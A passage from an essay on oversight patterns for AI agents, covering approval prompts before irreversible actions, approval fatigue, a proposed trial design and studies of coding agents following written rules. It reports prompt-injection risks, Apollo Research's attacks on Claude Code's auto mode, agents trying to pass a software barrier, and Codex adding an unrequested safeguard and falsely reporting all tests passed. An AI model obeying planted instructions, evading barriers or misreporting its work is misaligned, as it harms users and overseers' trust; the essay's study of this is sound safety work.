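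Green wrote about governments that use algorithms to advise officials, and an agent that acts for a private user differs in several ways. For example, the user can often choose a different agent, while someone who applies for a benefit can't choose a different state. But his central point still applies. "A person approves every consequential action" is a reason to give an agent more power, but a bad one if the person doesn't read the approval prompts.

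### What a written safeguard can still do

It is easy to overstate the case against codified safeguards, because their failures get more attention than the ordinary mistakes they prevent. In the checklist trial, one hospital in a poorer country properly gave antibiotics to only 30% of the patients who needed them to prevent infection before the checklist was introduced, and to 96% afterwards. Surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Even with the checklist, teams there did not complete all six measured steps for any patient, so an inspector would have marked every operation as non-compliant although patients were doing far better.

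Written safeguards probably help most in places like this, where people had been skipping an important step. In a hospital that already gives nearly everyone antibiotics on time, the same item adds little except another box to tick. For agents, safeguards would help most where builders now let an agent delete files permanently with no prompt, backup or restriction. Even a prompt that most people click through stops some mistakes. That benefit disappears if a builder adds the prompt instead of a backup, or gives the agent access to more files because of it.

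A written safeguard also gives staff something to point to when they object. If a checklist requires a junior nurse to ask the surgeon about missing instruments, the nurse can ask as part of the job rather than as a challenge to a superior. In their 2014 reply, Urbach and colleagues are sceptical that checklists reduce deaths, but they accept that research links checklists to better teamwork and more discussion of critical events. An engineer asked to release an agent without a safeguard could likewise point to a published pattern. How much this helps depends on the employer, as the designers interviewed by Maloku and colleagues had found with deceptive designs.

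A written requirement also makes omissions visible, because it distinguishes a missing safeguard from everything else a builder did not do. The surgical checklist required a final pause, so the observers in British operating theatres could report that teams attempted it in only 9% of operations. The researchers could count unlawful consent banners because the law set conditions that banners had to meet. Even the Nimrod safety case recorded which hazards were still open, and a customer who read it carefully could have asked about them.

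But someone has to watch whether staff follow the procedure. At the hospital Brown and colleagues studied, the forms in patients' notes showed 100% compliance, and the hospital would have gone on believing them if nobody had observed staff in the operating theatre, where compliance was 3.5%. The team then replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, coached staff, and changed the procedure in response to their complaints. The hospital became much safer as compliance rose to 63% over five rounds of observation, even though that is far below the figure in the notes.

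## What should an oversight pattern contain, and how could its effect be tested?

A builder could follow the example entry on irreversible actions to the letter and still produce a prompt that most people click through. The entry warned of approval fatigue, but it set no limit on prompts, required no test, and offered only two known uses as evidence. A revised version might read like this:

> **Ask a person before an irreversible action.** *Context.* An agent is working in someone's live files or accounts. Most of its steps are harmless, but a few are permanent. The person who answers understands the task, will bear the consequences of a mistake and has time to read. *Problem.* The agent may misread the task or follow an outsider's planted instructions, and the damage may be permanent before anyone notices. *Forces.* Every question uses up the person's attention, but skipping one lets an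 action through unchecked. A prompt that explains the consequences takes longer to read. *Solution.* First restrict what the agent can do, and make as many actions as possible reversible. Block actions that nobody should approve casually, let harmless ones run, and hold the rest until a person answers, using software that the agent cannot bypass. Show the exact action and its consequences, taken from the system's own records and not from the agent's description. After a refusal, block other routes to the same result. *Limit.* Allow ten prompts per session, which is a provisional figure. At the limit, stop the agent rather than approving the remaining actions automatically or bundling them into one question. *When it fails.* The person cannot recognise the harm from the screen, or the danger comes from a long chain of steps. If one wrong approval could destroy something irreplaceable, add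 a backup or restriction that still works after the person says yes. *Required test.* Give at least 40 typical users a normal session each, with one dangerous action planted near the end. Have someone outside the team choose these actions and keep them secret. Publish the share of planted actions that did lasting harm and the share of legitimate actions that users refused. Repeat the test after a major change to the prompt, the model or the users. *Evidence, December 2026.* There is strong evidence that software can hold an action until someone answers. Evidence that people then refuse harmful actions is conflicting (13.6% to 75.8% in experiments). There is no evidence that builders who read this entry make safer agents. *Known uses.* Magentic-UI uses this pattern. Claude Code relied on it until August 2026, when Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on individual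 and team plans. *Links.* "Limit permissions", "Show the plan first", "Make actions reversible", "Hand over when uncertain". *Review.* Review this entry in June 2027, and withdraw it if nobody has published a test result by December 2027.

### Why the entry needs these additions

The limit is there because Anthropic's testers refused less often as their sessions went on. No experiment supports choosing ten in particular. In the simulated day of 18 actions, people who judged only ten did no better, so a limit may not make anyone read more carefully. It should still push the builder to make changes, because an agent that stops at its tenth question every morning clearly needs tighter restrictions or more reversible actions. The agent has to stop at the limit because an outsider could otherwise plant instructions that use up the ten prompts on trivial requests before the harmful one.

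The failure conditions are there because CSIRO's entry on switching off an AI did not warn that people may fail to use the switch.

The test is required because records that people followed a procedure can be badly wrong, as some hospitals' records of the surgical checklist were. If 30 of 40 users stopped the planted action, the true rate would probably lie between 60% and 86%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is good enough to distinguish a prompt that most people use properly from one that most people ignore.

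Keeping the planted actions secret prevents a builder from preparing for them. Anthropic accepted a similar condition when Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's auto mode. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the check against them, and Apollo then ran a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. In that set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had missed before the change, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Without the second set, Anthropic might have shown only that auto mode could block the attacks Apollo had shared.

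Alexander's asterisks recorded how confident he and his co-authors felt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to operating such agents, has a better system. It lists the sources behind each practice and labels each source as strong evidence, directional evidence, or a null or conflicting result. It marks the author's experience as "narrative only". An oversight pattern needs a separate grade for each of its claims. Otherwise, a proof that software holds an action until someone answers a prompt could make the whole pattern look well supported, including the claim that people read the prompt.

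The review date helps keep readers from treating a first draft as final, as readers of *A Pattern Language* did. A review would also have shown that a change in Claude Code had made the original entry's list of known uses out of date.

These additions make the entry longer, but the designers who tried the ubiquitous computing patterns mostly leafed through them for pictures. A catalogue could show the context, solution, limit and test first and leave the rest for readers who want it.

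### What researchers have measured

Nobody seems to have run such a test on products built from a pattern catalogue. Researchers have mostly studied other questions. *How have we evaluated software pattern application?* (Riaz, Breaux and Williams, 2015) reviewed 30 studies in which people worked with software patterns. Sixteen of these were about maintenance. The most common of the 31 measures, used in 15 studies, was the time people took to complete a task. In 27% of cases where researchers used qualitative measures, they reported no method for reducing bias. Nine studies discussed no threats to their validity.

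The time people take on a task is easy to measure but hard to interpret. *On the Design of Empirical Studies to Evaluate Software Patterns* (Riaz, Williams and colleagues, 2012), an earlier survey of 19 studies, describes an experiment in which people with more guidance on patterns took longer and produced more correct solutions. Approval prompts raise the same problem, because a person who takes 33 seconds to decide may be confused or may be reading the prompt properly.

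The earlier survey lists 23 measures, including expert ratings, error counts and program size. None measures what happened to the people who used the finished software. That omission is understandable in research on maintenance, but the effect on users is the most important result for a safeguard.

One experiment in the survey suggests that detailed patterns can help. People redesigned a system with or without a detailed pattern for making software easier to use. Those given only the task description considered about a third as many of the necessary points as those given the full pattern and its examples. But Riaz and colleagues warn that people can succeed by copying a pattern's examples if the examples closely match the task. A fair test of an oversight catalogue should therefore use a product that the catalogue doesn't describe.

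### A trial with builders and users

Researchers could recruit 38 small teams of programmers, none with a safety specialist, and give the catalogue to a randomly chosen half. Each team would have a week to build an agent that manages files and email for a small office, and all would use the same language model. The teams without the catalogue could use any other documentation. The researchers would tell the teams that customers' files are valuable, but not that the trial is about safety.

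Twenty office workers would then use each finished product for an afternoon on copies of realistic files. Late in the session, the researchers would replace one of the agent's proposed actions with a dangerous one, such as permanently deleting the only copy of a signed contract. They would plant a different dangerous action for each of a product's 20 users and use the same 20 actions for every product. The main result would be the share of planted actions that did no lasting harm, whether because software blocked them, the user refused them or someone repaired the damage. The researchers would also record how many legitimate actions users refused and how long the work took.

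To work out how many users they need, the researchers have to guess how well the products will do. Anthropic's figure of 13.6% is a reasonable starting point for products that rely on ordinary prompts. Suppose they want to detect a rise to 25% in the catalogue group. The usual formula for the number of users in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.136 and 0.25. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is 7.85 × 0.305 ÷ 0.0130, or about 185 users per group.

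This formula treats each user's result as independent of the others. But 20 people who use the same product see the same prompt, and if it is confusing, it is likely to confuse many of them. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike their results are. It is the share of all the variation in results that comes from differences between products. If ρ is 0, it makes no difference which product a person uses. If ρ is 1, everyone with the same product gets the same result, so 20 users reveal no more than one would. With m users per product, the researchers have to multiply the number of users by the "design effect":

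design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 users per product and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. Each group then needs about 361 users, which rounds up to 19 products, so the whole trial would have 760 users. If products stop 13.6% of planted actions on average, a ρ of 0.05 implies that the rates for individual products typically differ from that average by about eight percentage points.

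Real products may differ much more than this. If one team's software blocks all permanent deletion, it protects every user who meets a planted deletion. Using 20 different dangerous actions helps, because few products will block all of them or none. The table shows how the required trial size grows with ρ.

| ρ | Design effect | Users needed per group | Products needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
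| 0 | 1 | 185 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 361 | 19 |
| 0.10 | 2.9 | 537 | 27 |
| 0.20 | 4.8 | 888 | 45 |
| 0.50 | 10.5 | 1,943 | 98 |

Adding users can't fully make up for a shortage of products. Even with thousands of users per product, a ρ of 0.05 would require ten products per group, and a ρ of 0.20 would require 37. The researchers should therefore run a pilot to estimate ρ before they decide how many teams to recruit. Recruiting 38 teams seems realistic, since 32 took part in the experiment on designing a bank, but people may drop out. In one study that Riaz and colleagues surveyed, 84 students signed up and the researchers could report results for only ten.

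A rise to 25% would show that the catalogue helps, but three-quarters of the planted actions would still do lasting harm. A rise to 50% would be much easier to detect, requiring 22 users per group before the adjustment and 43 after it. But that would mean only three products per group, so one unusually skilled team could decide the result.

A third group of teams could receive the same advice written as a plain list of guidelines. If they did as well as the catalogue group, the pattern form would have added little. This comparison would need at least another 19 teams, and more if the expected difference between patterns and guidelines is smaller.

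### Building the pattern into the tools

An alternative to a written entry is a default built into the tools, such as Anthropic's auto mode. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends any permission rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, even one the user wrote. Anthropic also designed auto mode's safety check never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, and stopped charging customers on individual and team plans for the extra processing. In October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on those plans.

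A company can also correct a default for everyone at once. Across all of Apollo's attacks, auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic's changes, and users did not have to learn anything. When an author corrects a pattern, products built from the old version stay as they are. But a mistake in a default also reaches everyone, including people who have never thought about the risk.

Many safeguards are also hard to express as a setting. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Ting Yan (2026) examined 481 public files of developers' instructions for Claude Code. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules that Yan's method found had a matching built-in control, depending on how exact the match had to be. For example, a permission setting can enforce "Never run npm publish", which forbids one command, but no built-in setting can enforce "never put customer secrets in logs", because the software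 would have to judge what counts as a secret. The method missed about a third of the security rules in a sample of files, so the percentages apply only to those it found.

Yan calls the instruction file a "write-only channel" because developers write a rule and never learn whether anything will enforce it. Toolkit makers could fix this by marking each rule as enforced by software or left to the model to follow. To compare defaults with written patterns, the trial could give some teams a toolkit that holds every permanent deletion for approval, instead of the catalogue.

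### Coding agents as readers

Coding agents now write much of the world's software, so they may be the most frequent readers of a pattern catalogue. An agent can read every entry in seconds and probably has the prior knowledge that human readers often lack. Several recent experiments have tested whether written guidance changes the code that agents produce.

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) provides the most encouraging result. Claude Code and Codex each built 100 web applications twice, once from a plain description and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. The added paragraph cut the number of problems reported by automated scanners from about 20 to 13.5 per application. Serious problems in the agents' own code fell from 103 to 54.

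But the agents also used about twice as many outside packages, and serious warnings about those packages rose from 198 to 344. Some of the packages had no purpose. Among the comparable applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts, 95% of those built with the paragraph included login or session packages, compared with 45% of those built without it. An agent that reads an entry about approval prompts might similarly add prompts to harmless actions and worsen approval fatigue, although the limit of ten would give it a reason not to.

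Most of the new warnings came from three packages that the agents had chosen themselves. The 12 applications that used only alternatives for the same jobs had no serious warnings, while the 67 that used at least one of the three averaged 5.1. Andročec did not assign the packages at random, but the difference suggests that an entry written for agents should name a tested component as well as describe the solution.

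Guidance has been less effective when agents add to existing software. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 186 features to add to real projects. Telling an agent exactly which kind of weakness to avoid raised the share of solutions that both worked and were secure only from 11.8% to 15.1%. The agent used Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, and newer models do better.

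However, newer models still copy patterns from existing code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents identical tasks in two versions of the same project, one in which similar code was secure and one in which it contained a vulnerability. GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed the largest difference, avoided the vulnerability in 91% of attempts in the secure version and 42% in the insecure one. A one-sentence reminder about security raised these figures to 100% and 68%. Three agents, asked to review code in which they had just introduced a vulnerability, identified it about 70% of the time.

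These results suggest that a pattern for agents should also include a working example of the checkpoint to copy and an instruction to look afterwards for any way around it. Without these, agents may add more unguarded deletions to a project that already contains one.

Rules can also conflict. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a one-page file of rules. One rule required them to do exactly what the task specified, and another required them to add a safeguard against repeated requests, which the tasks did not mention. Three agents followed the task. Codex added the safeguard, and its score on tests it could not see fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed; its own tests had passed, but it had failed more than half of the hidden ones. An agent's report that it has followed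 an oversight pattern is therefore no substitute for a test designed by someone else.

Dhuri also wanted to know whether the file would stop agents from taking forbidden actions, but the experiment could not show this. Agents tried to get past a software barrier in only five of 90 steps, three without the file and two with it. The barrier stopped all five attempts.

Longer guidance also has drawbacks. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* that agents generally obeyed the instruction files in software projects. The files raised costs by more than 20% on average without significantly increasing the number of tasks the agents completed. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) tested 31 published "skills", which are sets of instructions for particular kinds of work, and found that they reduced average success by 1.3% to 4.2%. In the skills that helped, rules about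 mistakes to avoid worked better than long examples. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites another experiment in which skills changed how agents worked but hardly changed how often they succeeded.

An agent that reads the revised entry will therefore probably build an approval prompt. None of these experiments involved users, so they did not test whether people would use such a prompt well. Coding agents could make the proposed trial much less work to prepare, since the 400 applications in Andročec's experiment took less than 28 hours of agent time to generate. But the results would then show whether the catalogue helps coding agents, not whether it helps human teams, and the researchers would still have to find 760 people to use the products.
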